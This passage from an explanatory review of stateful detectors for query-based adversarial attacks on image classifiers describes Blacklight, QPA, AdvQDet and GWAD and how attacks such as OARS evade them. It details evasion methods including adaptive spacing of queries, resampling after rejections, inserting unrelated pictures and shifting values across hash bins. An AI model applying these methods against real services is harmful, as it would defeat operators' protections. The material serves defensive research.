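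Hooda and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on real detectors. They measured false positives on a million images each from ImageNet and Tiny Images (the source of CIFAR-10), except for PIHA on ImageNet, where they extrapolated from 100,000. They measured detection on 100 nudged images. For both detectors, a higher detection rate always came with more false positives, and larger nudges worsened this trade-off. But the gradients estimated from larger nudges were also less effective at pushing the classifier towards a mistake.

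### What a stricter threshold costs

Feng and colleagues measured the trade-off by varying Blacklight's threshold, the share of hashes that can differ between two images that still count as a match. The default is 0.5, or half of the 50 hashes. Raising it to 0.7 lets Blacklight reject a query that shares only about 15 hashes with an earlier one, so it should catch attackers who spread their queries further apart.

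On about a million tiny images, this change raised the false positive rate, the share of ordinary queries wrongly rejected, from 0.2% to 0.9%. Li and colleagues had found a similar increase on CIFAR-10, where lowering the required overlap from 25 hashes to 15 raised the rate from 0.0% to 0.74%. Their default rate was probably lower because their table held fewer images, so each new image had fewer chances of a match.

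The stricter setting was better at detecting attackers with a looser perturbation limit. When the limit was three times the usual one, it detected all Boundary attacks and 70% of HopSkipJump attacks, compared with 75% and 55% for the default setting. At four times the usual limit, it detected only 40% of HopSkipJump attacks, no more than the default setting did.

Attacks are rare, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose Blacklight receives a million ordinary queries and one HopSkipJump attack of 1,000 queries. At the default threshold, it would flag about 960 of the attack's queries and 2,000 ordinary ones, so two flags in three would be wrong. At a threshold of 0.7, about nine in ten would be wrong. A rejected photograph is a minor nuisance for the customer, but a company that banned the account behind every flagged query would lose thousands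 of honest users to stop one attacker.

### Ordinary inputs that look alike

These figures come from collections of mostly unrelated pictures. Real customers also send the same picture twice, or one that someone else has already sent. Because all customers share one table, Blacklight rejects the second upload if two of them send the same popular photograph on the same day.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on similar images by downloading 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search words. The false positive rate averaged 0.37%, ranging from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". But they had first removed exact duplicates, about 1,036 per word. Blacklight would have rejected these too, raising the average to about 1.7%. A service could avoid rejecting duplicates by saving its answers and returning the saved answer for an identical image, since an attacker would learn nothing new from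 it.

At least one team decided against keeping a full record because it feared false alarms. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes a winning defence in a contest where entrants had to tell malicious files from harmless ones with no more than 1% false positives. The team considered storing every file it received, but feared that the organisers would resubmit harmless files as a check and that each repeat would count as a false alarm. It therefore compared new files only with earlier ones that its system had judged malicious. That can work for malware, because the attacker starts with a file that the classifier recognises as malicious. An attack on a photo-labelling service starts with an ordinary picture, such as one of a panda, which the service would have no reason to flag and store.

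Near-copies are harder to handle than exact ones. If a fixed camera watches an empty car park, each frame differs from the last only by faint noise and slight changes in the light. These differences look much like the small changes an attacker makes between queries, and Blacklight's rounding removes both. It may therefore answer the first frame of the day and reject the rest until something large moves or its record of past queries is cleared.

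In Hooda and colleagues' theorem, M is the average distance between ordinary images, which is very small for such a camera. Suppose that two frames differ on average by half the length of an attacker's nudge, and that the features preserve distances exactly, so K_U equals K_L. Random nudges to thousands of pixel values all have nearly the same length, so the detector can catch them only if R reaches that length. This requires 1/(1 − α_fp) to be at least 2, which means a false-positive rate of at least 50%. The limit hardly mattered for varied photographs, but here it rules out any useful detector that relies on distance alone.

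Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on video, using 587,137 frames from YouTube clips of well-known people, and reported a false-positive rate of 1.74%. They had again removed identical frames, 33,227 of them. If Blacklight had rejected those too, the rate would have been about 7%. People in such clips also tend to move, which makes the frames easier to tell apart than those from a fixed camera.

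*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reports a test of Blacklight on 100 harmless sequences, each made of 50 successive stills from real camera feeds. Blacklight flagged all 100 with its default CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its default ImageNet settings. If a single flagged frame is enough to flag a sequence, counting sequences gives a higher false-alarm rate than counting frames. Even at 1.74% per frame, about 58% of 50-frame sequences would contain at least one false alarm if errors were independent, but Blacklight flagged considerably more than that on these fixed cameras.

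The researchers then tuned Blacklight for the best overall accuracy, mainly by making its rounding finer. The tuned version flagged none of the camera sequences, but it caught only 53 of 100 attack sequences with the CIFAR-10 settings and 41 of 100 with the ImageNet settings. The default had caught all 100 under each. Finer rounding preserves the small differences between attack queries as well as those between camera frames.

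## The attack that learned from being rejected

Blacklight rejects any query that is too similar to an earlier one, and the sender can see the rejection. The attacker loses that query but learns that it was too close, and learns from each answered query that it was far enough from everything in the table. After enough of both, the attacker knows roughly how far apart queries have to be and can keep them just beyond that distance. Feng and colleagues built an attack on this idea in 2023 and named it Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling, or OARS. The oracle is the defended service, whose replies show whether a query was too similar. Rejection sampling is a statistical method that draws candidates at random and discards those that fail some condition, and in OARS the defence does the discarding.

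### One changed setting

The same researchers first found a simpler weakness. In NES, σ is the size of the random nudges. Li and colleagues had tested Blacklight with σ at 0.001, the value used in the original 2018 attack. *Investigating Stateful Defenses Against Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (2023), an early version of the OARS paper, reports results for larger nudges, with everything else unchanged. The table gives the share of images that a classifier protected by Blacklight still labelled correctly after the attack.

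| Images | No attack | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 82.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.3% | 73.0% | 28.0% | 50.0% |

With σ at 0.01, the CIFAR-10 classifier was less accurate than random guessing among the ten classes. The successful attacks took about 300 queries on average, and Blacklight rejected 2.4% of those queries.

A rough calculation shows why. Blacklight rejects a query only if its fingerprint shares more than 25 of 50 hashes with an earlier query's. Two queries made by independently nudging the same CIFAR-10 picture, with σ at 0.001, differ by about 0.3 brightness steps per pixel value on average. Blacklight's bins are 50 steps wide, so about 0.6% of values land in different bins. A window of 20 values then stays the same with probability 0.994²⁰, or about 89%, and the two fingerprints should share about 45 hashes. With σ at 0.01,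 the average difference is 2.9 steps and about 6% of values change bins. Only about 30% of windows stay the same, so the fingerprints share about 15 hashes, too few for Blacklight to reject the query.

Larger nudges do make the gradient estimate worse, which is probably why σ = 0.05 did less damage on ImageNet than σ = 0.01. Both this paper and Hooda and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the loss of quality. But with the 64 directions used here, the theorem puts the chance of a bad estimate below 2e⁻⁶⁴ for any σ, so it can't explain why one setting did worse than another. The experiments are better evidence, and they show that an attack can still work with nudges ten times the usual size. NES had failed in Blacklight's own tests because Li and colleagues ran it with a setting chosen for undefended classifiers.

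### Adapting and resampling

OARS measures the right spacing instead of guessing it. The attacker looks for a way of altering each query x, written T(x), that meets two conditions:

d(h(T(x)), c) ≥ τ for every c in the query store, and F(T(x)) ≈ F(x).

Here h is the detector's feature extractor, d is the distance between two descriptions, τ is the threshold and F is the classifier. The altered query must be far enough from every stored query to get an answer, but close enough to x for the answer to be useful. The attacker therefore wants the smallest alteration that the detector lets through.

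The adapt stage finds σ by binary search. In the early version of the attack, σ could lie anywhere between 0.001 and 0.5. The attacker first tries the midpoint, 0.25, by sending 20 queries nudged by that amount. If the system rejects fewer than a tenth of them, the attacker lowers σ, and otherwise raises it. Suppose rejections become rare once σ reaches 0.012. The system rejects few queries at 0.25, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.017 but too many at 0.009, and the search settles at 0.0122 after ten rounds, or 200 queries. The attacker doesn't need to know what kind of detector is in use, because the search relies only on whether the system rejects a query.

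Some queries will still collide by chance. In the resample stage, the attacker replaces each rejected query with a new random draw of the same kind. If a gradient estimate needs 64 answers and the system rejects five queries, the attacker draws five more. If the system rejects a third of all queries, the attacker needs an average of one and a half queries per answer.

The two stages apply to each of the three operations that make up a query-based attack:

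- For a **gradient estimate**, the attacker adapts the size of the nudges and resamples the directions.
- For a **step**, the new image has to be far enough from the old one, so the attacker adapts the length of the step. If the system rejects the step anyway, the attacker tries another direction. The OARS version of Square adapts the size and number of the squares it recolours, and may make up to 300 attempts at a single step.
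- For a **boundary search**, each halving brings the next query closer to the last, so a collision is almost certain if the search goes on long enough. The attacker can accept a rougher position. In the early OARS version of Boundary, if the system rejects every move towards the original picture, the attacker keeps the best image from before the move and continues from there.

### What OARS did to the detectors of 2023

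Feng and colleagues added OARS to the six standard attacks and ran them against four detectors: Stateful Detection, Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA. The last protects a malware classifier for industrial devices connected to the internet. They used 100 samples for each combination and allowed up to 100,000 queries per sample. Against Stateful Detection, ordinary attacks succeeded without OARS, using only a few accounts. Against the other three, OARS greatly raised the success rates.

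With OARS, the success rate of NES against Blacklight rose from 0% to 99% on CIFAR-10, using about 1,540 queries. On ImageNet it rose from 0% to 100%, but the attack needed about 10,551 queries. OARS helped some other attacks less. Boundary succeeded on only 38% of ImageNet images, even with 100,000 queries available. In general, attacks needed more queries when the images were larger and there were more classes, as they do without a defence.

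They repeated the CIFAR-10 test against Blacklight on 1,000 images and tested a system that ran Blacklight and PIHA together. Without OARS, every attack in the table had a 0% success rate against both setups.

| Attack with OARS | Blacklight: success | Queries | Blacklight and PIHA: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 96% | 1,585 | 81% | 1,627 |
| Square | 93% | 206 | 95% | 205 |
| HopSkipJump | 86% | 1,573 | 67% | 3,159 |
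| QEBA | 97% | 1,324 | 91% | 2,078 |
| SurFree | 83% | 149 | 63% | 137 |
| Boundary | 99% | 2,819 | 89% | 2,821 |

At commercial prices, the additional queries cost the attacker from under $1 to about $18. The attacker also has to choose sensible limits for the binary search once for each new collection of images. The researchers usually did this in under 15 minutes with about 1,000 queries, then used the same limits against every detector.

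A small test on text gave a similar result. TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers, deletes one word at a time to find out which words matter, then replaces those with synonyms. It fooled a classifier on all 100 samples, but on none after the researchers added a version of Blacklight that compares the meanings of texts. They then applied the idea behind OARS to edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate two texts. The attack now added and removed words and spaces until its queries were far enough apart, and it succeeded on 78% of samples. However, it changed 20% of the words on average, which a reader would probably notice.

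### Attempted repairs

The obvious fix is the stricter threshold of 0.7, where about 15 shared hashes are enough to reject a query. On CIFAR-10, two NES queries with σ at 0.01 share roughly that many, and the share of images still labelled correctly after this attack rose from 6% to 77%. On ImageNet, it rose only from 28% to 31%. Blacklight uses longer windows there, of 50 values, which are more likely to contain a value that has changed bins, so two such queries share only two or three hashes.

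Even on CIFAR-10, the improvement lasted only until the attacker measured the new threshold. Feng and colleagues took the images that had survived the ordinary NES or Boundary attack and attacked them again with early versions of OARS that adapt their spacing. The table shows the share of images still labelled correctly with the threshold at 0.7. The neural hash, which replaces Blacklight's fingerprint, comes from a network trained to recognise altered copies of a picture.

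| Images and detector | Ordinary NES | Adaptive NES | Ordinary Boundary | Adaptive Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blacklight | 66% | 10% | 91% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, neural hash | 57% | 11% | 24% | 12% |
| ImageNet, Blacklight | 31% | 8% | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet, neural hash | 67% | 44% | 62% | 55% |

Adaptive NES needed about 900 queries per successful attack against the stricter Blacklight on CIFAR-10. The system rejected about 290 of them (32%), but each rejection used up only one query. Raising the threshold further, to 0.9, wasn't practical because the detector rejected too many ordinary pictures. Even 0.7 brings more false alarms than the default. Changing the hash settings, such as the width of the bins, moves the point where rejections begin, but a binary search can find the new point too.

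The neural hash did best on large photographs. Of the 78% of ImageNet images that the classifier labelled correctly before any attack, more than half survived adaptive NES and about seven in ten survived adaptive Boundary. The hash was the most promising repair, and later detectors developed the approach further.

Ordinary perceptual hashes didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers tested three popular ones on CIFAR-10, only 4% to 6% of images survived adaptive NES, about half as many as with Blacklight's own fingerprint or the neural hash. Against adaptive Boundary, 14% to 15% survived, slightly more than with the neural hash. Because perceptual hashes produce many false matches, the defender has to set a strict limit on what counts as a match. At limits that honest customers could tolerate, detection fell quickly as the attacker made larger changes to the images.

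Combining two detectors makes attacks harder because each query has to get past both. Blacklight and PIHA together reduced the success of most attacks, as the earlier table shows, and roughly doubled the number of queries HopSkipJump needed. But even the least successful attack still worked on 63% of images. The attacker needs one spacing that satisfies both detectors, and can find it by search without knowing that there are two. Using both also exposes honest customers to false alarms from each.

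A defender could also return a random label instead of announcing a rejection, but the attacker can still detect most collisions. Suppose an attacker sends a clear picture of a panda, gets "panda", and then sends a nearly identical copy. If the second answer is "toaster", the copy has collided. With a thousand classes, a random label will differ from "panda" about 999 times in 1,000, so the attacker can calibrate the spacing on easy pictures and then use it on hard ones. Random labels are also worse for honest customers than Blacklight's rejections, because a customer whose picture is wrongly flagged gets what looks like an ordinary answer and can't tell that something went wrong.

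An attacker who knows how Blacklight computes its fingerprints may need hardly any feedback. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, the attacker divides the row of pixel values into blocks as long as Blacklight's window, picks one value at random in each block, and raises or lowers it by the width of a bin. In a CIFAR-10 image, this moves about 150 of the 3,072 values to another bin, and about five in six of the sliding windows contain at least one changed value. Two fingerprints of the same picture should then share about eight hashes or fewer. The attacker still has to find the bin width and window length by trial and error, but doesn't need to search again for each picture. The researchers combined this method with the Boundary attack and produced an adversarial example that Blacklight did not detect, although they give no success rate.

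### When attacker and defender both learn

OARS adjusts the spacing of its queries but otherwise follows the rules of the attack it is built on. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) let the attacker tune every setting of its attack, and let the defender do the same for its defence. The attacker and defender both used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and shifts towards those that earn a reward.

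The researchers start from a theoretical argument. HopSkipJump closes in on an adversarial example as long as the classifier always answers truthfully, even if the classifier was trained on adversarial examples. To stop the attack, a system must therefore sometimes refuse to answer or answer falsely, and it must be able to treat the same image differently depending on earlier queries. But an attacker can learn the best way around a defence that follows a fixed rule, so the researchers conclude that the defender has to keep learning too.

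Their defence gives false answers to queries that it flags as part of an attack. It uses a neural network that places similar images close together, and it stores the last query it flagged. If a new query falls within a certain distance of that one, the system returns the second most likely class instead of the most likely. The defender's program learns what distance to use for each query. Suppose an attacker wants a picture of a panda labelled "bus", and is moving an image that the classifier already labels "bus" towards the panda. If the system flags the next query and returns "panda", the attacker concludes that the image has crossed the boundary, and turns back too early.

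The attacker's program controls three settings of HopSkipJump: the size of the nudges, the number of queries per gradient estimate and the length of the steps. It controls four settings of BAGS, a refined version of Boundary. When the defence proved too strong, the researchers also let it disguise queries, for instance by rotating or shifting them. Each attack had to produce a particular wrong label on CIFAR-10 within 5,000 queries, and the researchers tested it on the same 100 pairs of images each time. These are the success rates:

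| Attack settings | Defence | BAGS | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 5% | 100% |
| Learned | None | 100% | 100% |
| Default | False answers, fixed distance | 0% | 7% |
| Learned | False answers, fixed distance | 93% | 85% |
| Default | False answers, learned distance | 0% | 0% |
| Learned | False answers, learned and then frozen | 30% | 2% |
| Learned | Both sides learning, best case for the attacker | 5% | 23% |
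| Learned | Both sides learning, best case for the defender | 0% | 1% |

The first two rows have no defence. With its default settings, BAGS failed on 95 of 100 pairs, and a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that the classifier was robust. After tuning, BAGS succeeded on all 100. The defence with a fixed distance looked nearly perfect against default attacks but failed against tuned ones. Only a defence that had learned its distance held up well. Once that defence stopped learning, BAGS succeeded somewhat more often.

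On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the learned defence was weaker. The two tuned attacks succeeded on 39% and 36% of pairs when the defence was frozen. When both sides were learning, they succeeded on 8% and 36% in the attacker's best case.

False answers had little effect on honest users in these tests. The share of ordinary images labelled correctly stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 91.7%. But the ordinary queries were unrelated pictures with some noise added, not near-identical frames from a fixed camera. The attacker's program also needs many practice attacks to learn good settings, and the 5,000-query limit does not include these. That effort may not be worthwhile for someone who wants to fool a service once, but someone who plans thousands of attacks could spread it across them.

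Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also compared their attack with OARS. Against Blacklight, OARS succeeded on 1% of pairs with BAGS and 50% with HopSkipJump, while their tuned attacks succeeded on 98% and 78%. The comparison is unfair to OARS, which depends on knowing when a query is rejected, because their test system made rejections look like ordinary failures. The tuned attacks worked under the same conditions, and their reward came from getting closer to the original picture. An attacker can therefore learn to get past Blacklight by watching which settings make progress, even if the system hides every rejection.

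The learned defence stopped OARS completely with BAGS. With HopSkipJump, OARS succeeded on 50% of pairs against a defence trained on the researchers' own attack, the same rate as against Blacklight. Retraining the defence against OARS itself cut that to 5%. On CIFAR-10, good protection against HopSkipJump therefore depended on training against the right attack, which a real defender doesn't know in advance.

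### How later detectors fared against OARS

The 2023 success rates were measured against the detectors of that time. *AdvQDet* (2024) compares images with a version of CLIP, a large image-recognition network, retrained to give altered copies of a picture nearly the same description. In its developers' tests, none of the OARS versions of the six attacks succeeded, and the detector caught them after about three queries on average. When it detects a collision, it returns the answer it gave to the most similar earlier query, which hides the collision better than a random label would. An attacker who sends a near-copy of a panda picture gets "panda" again and can't tell from the label whether the system flagged it. Other detectors, such as the one in *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), examine whole sequences of queries instead of relying on the distance between two. By the time Ali, Azad and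 colleagues wrote *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, OARS had a reported success rate of 0% against three detectors, although other attacks got past all three.

A 0% success rate is evidence for a defence only if the attack was run well, and OARS has many settings that can be chosen badly. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* includes a new run of OARS against Blacklight with its default settings, using 20 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and up to 50,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, neither HopSkipJump nor Boundary succeeded on any image. Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 86% and 99% for the same two attacks, with fewer than 3,000 queries on average. On ImageNet, the new run succeeded on seven of the 20 images with HopSkipJump and on eleven with Boundary.

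The attacks in the new run were slow even without a defence. HopSkipJump needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries per image and Boundary 30,000 to 35,000, whereas Li and colleagues had measured medians of 957 and 2,076 on CIFAR-10. A stricter perturbation limit or poor settings could explain part of the gap. Either way, an attack that uses half its query budget on an undefended classifier has little left for the extra queries that OARS needs. In the same run, the attacks scored 0% against the paper's new detector. On CIFAR-10 this can't show that the detector is better than Blacklight, because the attacks also scored 0% against Blacklight. The ImageNet result is more informative because the same attacks beat Blacklight on some images there.

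## Detectors that judge whole sequences of queries

Feng and colleagues used OARS to get past detectors that compare queries in pairs, by keeping each query just far enough from the earlier ones. But an attacker who does this still has to send dozens or hundreds of versions of one picture, which ordinary customers seldom do. Four detectors from 2024 to 2026 exploit this difference. Three examine many queries together, and the fourth uses an image encoder trained to give all the queries in an attack nearly the same description.

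Looking at many queries lets the defender use weak matches. A detector that rejects a query after a single match needs a strict threshold because, as Hooda and colleagues showed, catching more attack queries also means more false alarms. If an alarm requires fifteen matches, the defender can count much weaker ones, since a chance resemblance between two customers' photographs won't trigger the alarm by itself. The drawback is delay, because the defender has to answer the first queries of every attack.

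### Linking queries into a graph

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes QPA, a detector that links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless their similarity is below a low threshold. Similarity is the share of hashes that two queries' fingerprints have in common, and QPA uses PIHA's fingerprint for colour pictures. The developers set the threshold so that only a tenth of the similarities among 1,000 harmless starter queries exceed it.

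Suppose a pairwise detector rejects any query with a similarity of 0.5 or more, and an attacker uses OARS to keep every query's similarity at 0.4. The table shows eight queries from this attacker and eight from ordinary customers.

| Query | Attack | Links to | Ordinary use | Links to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | panda | – | panda | – |
| 2 | panda, nudge A | 1 | bus | – |
| 3 | panda, nudge B | 1 | lemon | – |
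| 4 | panda, nudge C | 1 | same bus, second photo | 2 |
| 5 | panda after one step | 1 | beach | – |
| 6 | stepped panda, nudge D | 5 | dog | – |
| 7 | stepped panda, nudge E | 5 | street | – |
| 8 | stepped panda, nudge F | 5 | cake | – |

Queries 2, 3 and 4 link to query 1 because each is one nudge away from it. They are further from each other, since getting from one to another means undoing one nudge and adding a different one. Drawn as a graph, the attack looks like two stars joined by a line, one centred on query 1 and the other on query 5. A longer attack adds more stars. The ordinary queries form one pair and six separate points.

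QPA scores each connected group by summing its similarities. The attack has seven links of 0.4, so it scores 2.8. If the two bus photographs have a similarity of 0.9, their group scores 0.9. The pairwise detector would have rejected the second bus and answered every query in the attack. Averaging the similarities would also score the buses higher than the attack, at 0.9 against 0.4. An attacker can lower each similarity, but every query still adds to the sum.

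QPA then decides in two stages. The first is Grubbs's test, a standard check for outliers, which calculates

G = (highest score − mean score) / standard deviation.

If G is too large to be plausibly due to chance, QPA sets that group aside as suspicious and repeats the test on the rest. In the second stage, a graph neural network checks whether each suspicious group of more than 15 queries has the shape of an attack. The developers trained it on harmless queries and on five sequences from each attack. Without this second stage, the false positive rate in a test with HopSkipJump rose from about zero to 5.29%.

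In the main tests, attack queries made up 1% of the traffic. QPA caught 96% of the queries from six unmodified attacks and wrongly flagged 0.04% of ordinary ones. QPA needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, compared with about five for Blacklight and PIHA.

The developers tested QPA against two adaptive attacks. Query blinding with small rotations, shifts and changes of scale succeeded 0.29% of the time. OARS succeeded on an average of 4.08% of images against QPA, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. In one OARS version of NES, more than 97% of queries got past each of the older detectors, and the attack succeeded after about 3,000 queries. Against QPA, each similarity also stayed below the usual threshold, but the group's score kept rising, and the attack ran out of usable moves after 614 queries.

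OARS did best on CIFAR-10, where its version of Square succeeded on 20% of images and its version of QEBA on 18%. The developers explain that on some images these attacks fooled the classifier within ten queries, before QPA had enough queries to judge. Faster attacks would make this problem worse. The 2026 attack that fooled commercial services with a median of 21 to 23 queries would finish at about the time QPA usually raises its first alarm.

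QPA clears its records every 24 hours, so an attacker can wait for the reset, as with Blacklight. The developers estimate that this would take 333 days per image. They divide an average of 6,721 queries per attack by about 20 queries a day, but that average includes some very slow attacks. By their figures, SurFree needs 167 queries on CIFAR-10 without a defence, and QPA detects it after about 45, so the attack would take about four days. Square on ImageNet would take about 20 days.

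QPA keeps one graph for all users because its developers assume that an attacker can change accounts freely. They also assume that each attack query will resemble an earlier one closely enough to be linked to it. A query too dissimilar to be linked adds nothing to any score, so QPA still has a pairwise threshold, though a much lower one. The developers argue that an attacker who spaced queries widely enough to avoid links would learn too little from the answers. Their tests support this for the six attacks they used, five of which ran under an ℓ2 limit.

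### An encoder that recognises the starting picture

The detector in *AdvQDet* still flags a query when it is too similar to a single earlier one, so its decision is pairwise. Information about attack sequences enters the detector only through the training of its encoder.

It starts from CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into 512 numbers. The developers kept the encoder and added 20 trainable inputs, called prompt tokens, which accompany every picture and adjust the encoder's output. They trained these on pairs of altered copies of ImageNet photographs. For two copies a and b of the same photograph, training tries to reduce

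L(a, b) = −log [ exp(sim(a, b)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(a, k)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity between two descriptions, k runs over the other copies in the batch, including b, and τ controls how strongly the closest ones count. The loss is small when a is much closer to b than to copies of other photographs.

AdvQDet's training gives equal weight to copies with ordinary changes, such as cropping, and copies that the developers also altered with a white-box attack, by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The encoder therefore learns to ignore the kind of change that an attacker makes. In use, AdvQDet flags a query if its cosine similarity to any stored query exceeds 0.95 for small pictures or 0.90 for large ones.

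In its developers' tests, AdvQDet stopped all seven attacks on five image collections. It detected 97% of the attacks within three queries and 99% within five, while Blacklight detected about half within five. AdvQDet can detect attacks this early because it doesn't wait for a pattern to build up. Comparing a query with a million stored descriptions took under 3 milliseconds on a graphics card.

OARS also failed against AdvQDet every time, so the detector's developers tried two stronger attackers. One knew the original CLIP encoder but not the prompt tokens, and the other knew the whole detector. Both alternated between one step of an ordinary query-based attack and ten steps of a white-box attack on the encoder, meant to make the new query look unlike the earlier ones. Full knowledge of the detector lowered the similarity slightly, but AdvQDet still caught both attackers within five queries.

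AdvQDet's developers did not measure a false positive rate. They argue that a good encoder can separate natural images, which are spread out, from attack queries, which cluster. How well this works depends on what customers send. Ali and colleagues later found false matches for 6% of pictures of lemons and 58% of pictures of great white sharks. Because AdvQDet repeats its earlier answer after a match, a customer whose picture of a shark resembles someone else's earlier picture of a whale may be told "whale", with no sign of an error.

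AdvQDet relies on the assumption that an attacker can disguise a query only by altering the picture slightly, so that the encoder will still recognise it. An attacker who put part of the panda into an unrelated scene would challenge that assumption directly.

### The angle between one change and the next

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ignore how similar the queries are and look at how they change. If xᵢ is the latest query, the latest change is δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁. Delta Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two successive changes:

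DS = (δᵢ₋₁ · δᵢ) / (‖δᵢ₋₁‖ ‖δᵢ‖).

A value of 1 means the two changes point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Query-based attacks produce characteristic angles between the changes they make to a picture. If an attacker nudges each of a picture's three pixel values in turn, the nudges are at right angles to each other. HopSkipJump uses a new direction for each query, while NES sends its nudges in opposite pairs.

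| Attack | Three successive nudges | First change | Second change | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | −1/(√2 · √2) = −0.5 |
| NES | (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | −2/(2 · √2) ≈ −0.71 |

Real attacks nudge every value at once in random directions, but the result is almost the same. The supplement to *Mind the Gap* explains that two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, its formula gives a less than 0.1% chance that they are more than about four degrees off.

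The angle doesn't depend on the size of the nudges. If the attacker doubles them, both changes double and the cosine stays the same. Spacing queries further apart, as OARS does, therefore doesn't hide the pattern.

Three unrelated photographs also give a value of about −0.5 on average, because the middle one appears in both changes with opposite signs. Ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures averaged −0.494, almost exactly the value for HopSkipJump. But their values are widely spread because photographs differ in brightness and contrast, whereas an attack's values cluster in one or a few narrow peaks.

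The detector, Gradient Watch Adversarial Detection (GWAD), sorts the last 256 values into a histogram with 201 bins. A small neural network classifies the histogram as ordinary traffic or one of six attacks. The attack data for training came from only ten pictures per method. For the harmless class, Park and colleagues used values drawn from bell curves instead of real customers' queries.

GWAD recognised at least 99.4% of the attack histograms for each of the six methods. A version trained on CIFAR-10 also worked on ImageNet, and it always detected QEBA and SurFree, which were not in its training data. The OARS versions of NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA failed against GWAD, while the OARS version of Square succeeded on 5% of images.

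Park and colleagues also designed attacks on GWAD. Randomly varying the size of the nudges hardly affected detection. Shifting the average nudge away from zero harmed the attacks more than the detector. GWAD still detected every attack at shifts up to 80% of the largest tested. At the largest shift, HopSkipJump succeeded only 62% of the time and NES 10%.

A simpler way to evade GWAD is to send ordinary pictures between the attack queries, which breaks up the sequence of changes. GWAD remained effective with up to 1.5 ordinary pictures per attack query. With two, it detected about 80% of attacks, and with ten it detected almost none. The extra pictures would cost an attacker little. Sign-Opt, another hard-label attack, needed 2,221 queries, so adding ten ordinary pictures for each would bring the total to about 24,400. At the $1.50 per thousand that Google charged in 2019, the bill would rise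 from about $3 to about $37.

On a busy service, other customers' pictures would come between the attack queries. The defender could keep a separate history for each account, but an attacker could then spread the queries over several accounts, as they could against Stateful Detection.

Park and colleagues address this with the Screener, which removes unrelated pictures before GWAD calculates any angles. It shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 pixels, reduces it to outlines and compares it with the last 100 queries. For each pair, it counts the outline pixels that appear in only one picture and divides by the total number of outline pixels in the two pictures. GWAD examines the query only if the result is low enough. With ten ordinary pictures per attack query, the Screener raised the detection rate from almost nothing to more than 99%.

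The Screener again uses a pairwise threshold, so an attacker who can alter a picture's outlines enough may get past it. Park and colleagues tested it against attacks with ordinary pictures mixed in, but they didn't combine this with OARS. The Screener's memory also holds only the last 100 queries, which cover one second of traffic at 100 queries a second. Memories of up to 1,000 queries worked about as well in their tests, but an attacker can get around those too by waiting longer between queries.

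### Salted hashing and a test of the scores

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), by Lee, Fang and Chang, presents a detector that examines the classifier's answers as well as the queries. It first groups similar queries, then tests whether the scores in a group follow a pattern over time.

The first phase depends on a salt, a secret random value that a system mixes into data before hashing it. Someone who knows the hash function but not the salt can't work out the hash, and so can't search offline for an image that will evade detection. Lee, Fang and Chang evaded Blacklight despite its secret values, because moving a pixel value by the full width of a bin puts it in a different bin wherever the bins begin.

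Their own detector makes the bins wider, 80 brightness steps instead of 50, and adds chance to the rounding. After rounding a value down to its bin, it sometimes moves it up to the next bin, with probability

(1/w) · (r/q),

where w is the number of values in a window, r is the value's distance above the bottom of its bin, and q is the width of the bin. With w at 20 and q at 80, a value 60 steps above the bottom moves up 3.75% of the time. As a result, two queries that match on one occasion may not match on another.

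This makes it harder for an attacker to measure the right spacing. The OARS version of HopSkipJump settled on nudges of up to 13.7 brightness steps on CIFAR-10, compared with 14.9 when the detector used ordinary rounding. Some mismatches were due to chance, so the search stopped at nudges too small to avoid detection reliably. Avoiding detection by Blacklight required nudges of only about 6.5 steps. A single nudge of nearly 14 steps already exceeds the usual ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13 steps.

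Once a group contains 15 queries, the detector moves to the second phase. It takes the class the classifier gave to the first query, such as "panda", and follows the score for that class through the group. An attacker uses earlier answers to choose later queries, so this score should tend to drift, but Lee, Fang and Chang expect it to vary without a pattern in frames from a fixed camera.

The detector checks for drift with the Ljung–Box test, which calculates

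Q = n(n + 2) · Σ ρₖ² / (n − k),  summed over k = 1, …, h

where n is the number of scores, ρₖ is the correlation between scores k queries apart, and h is the largest gap considered. If 15 scores fall by the same amount each time, the correlation between neighbours is 0.8. With h at 1, Q is then about 11.7. Unrelated scores would exceed 5.0 only about 2.5% of the time, which is the detector's cut-off for raising an alarm.

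In the main test, the researchers mixed attack queries with unrelated photographs and camera stills. The detector caught nearly all of the queries from five attacks, including a version of HopSkipJump built to evade Blacklight. On average, it needed 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The researchers had chosen its thresholds using only Square, so its success against the other four attacks suggests that the method is not specific to one attack.

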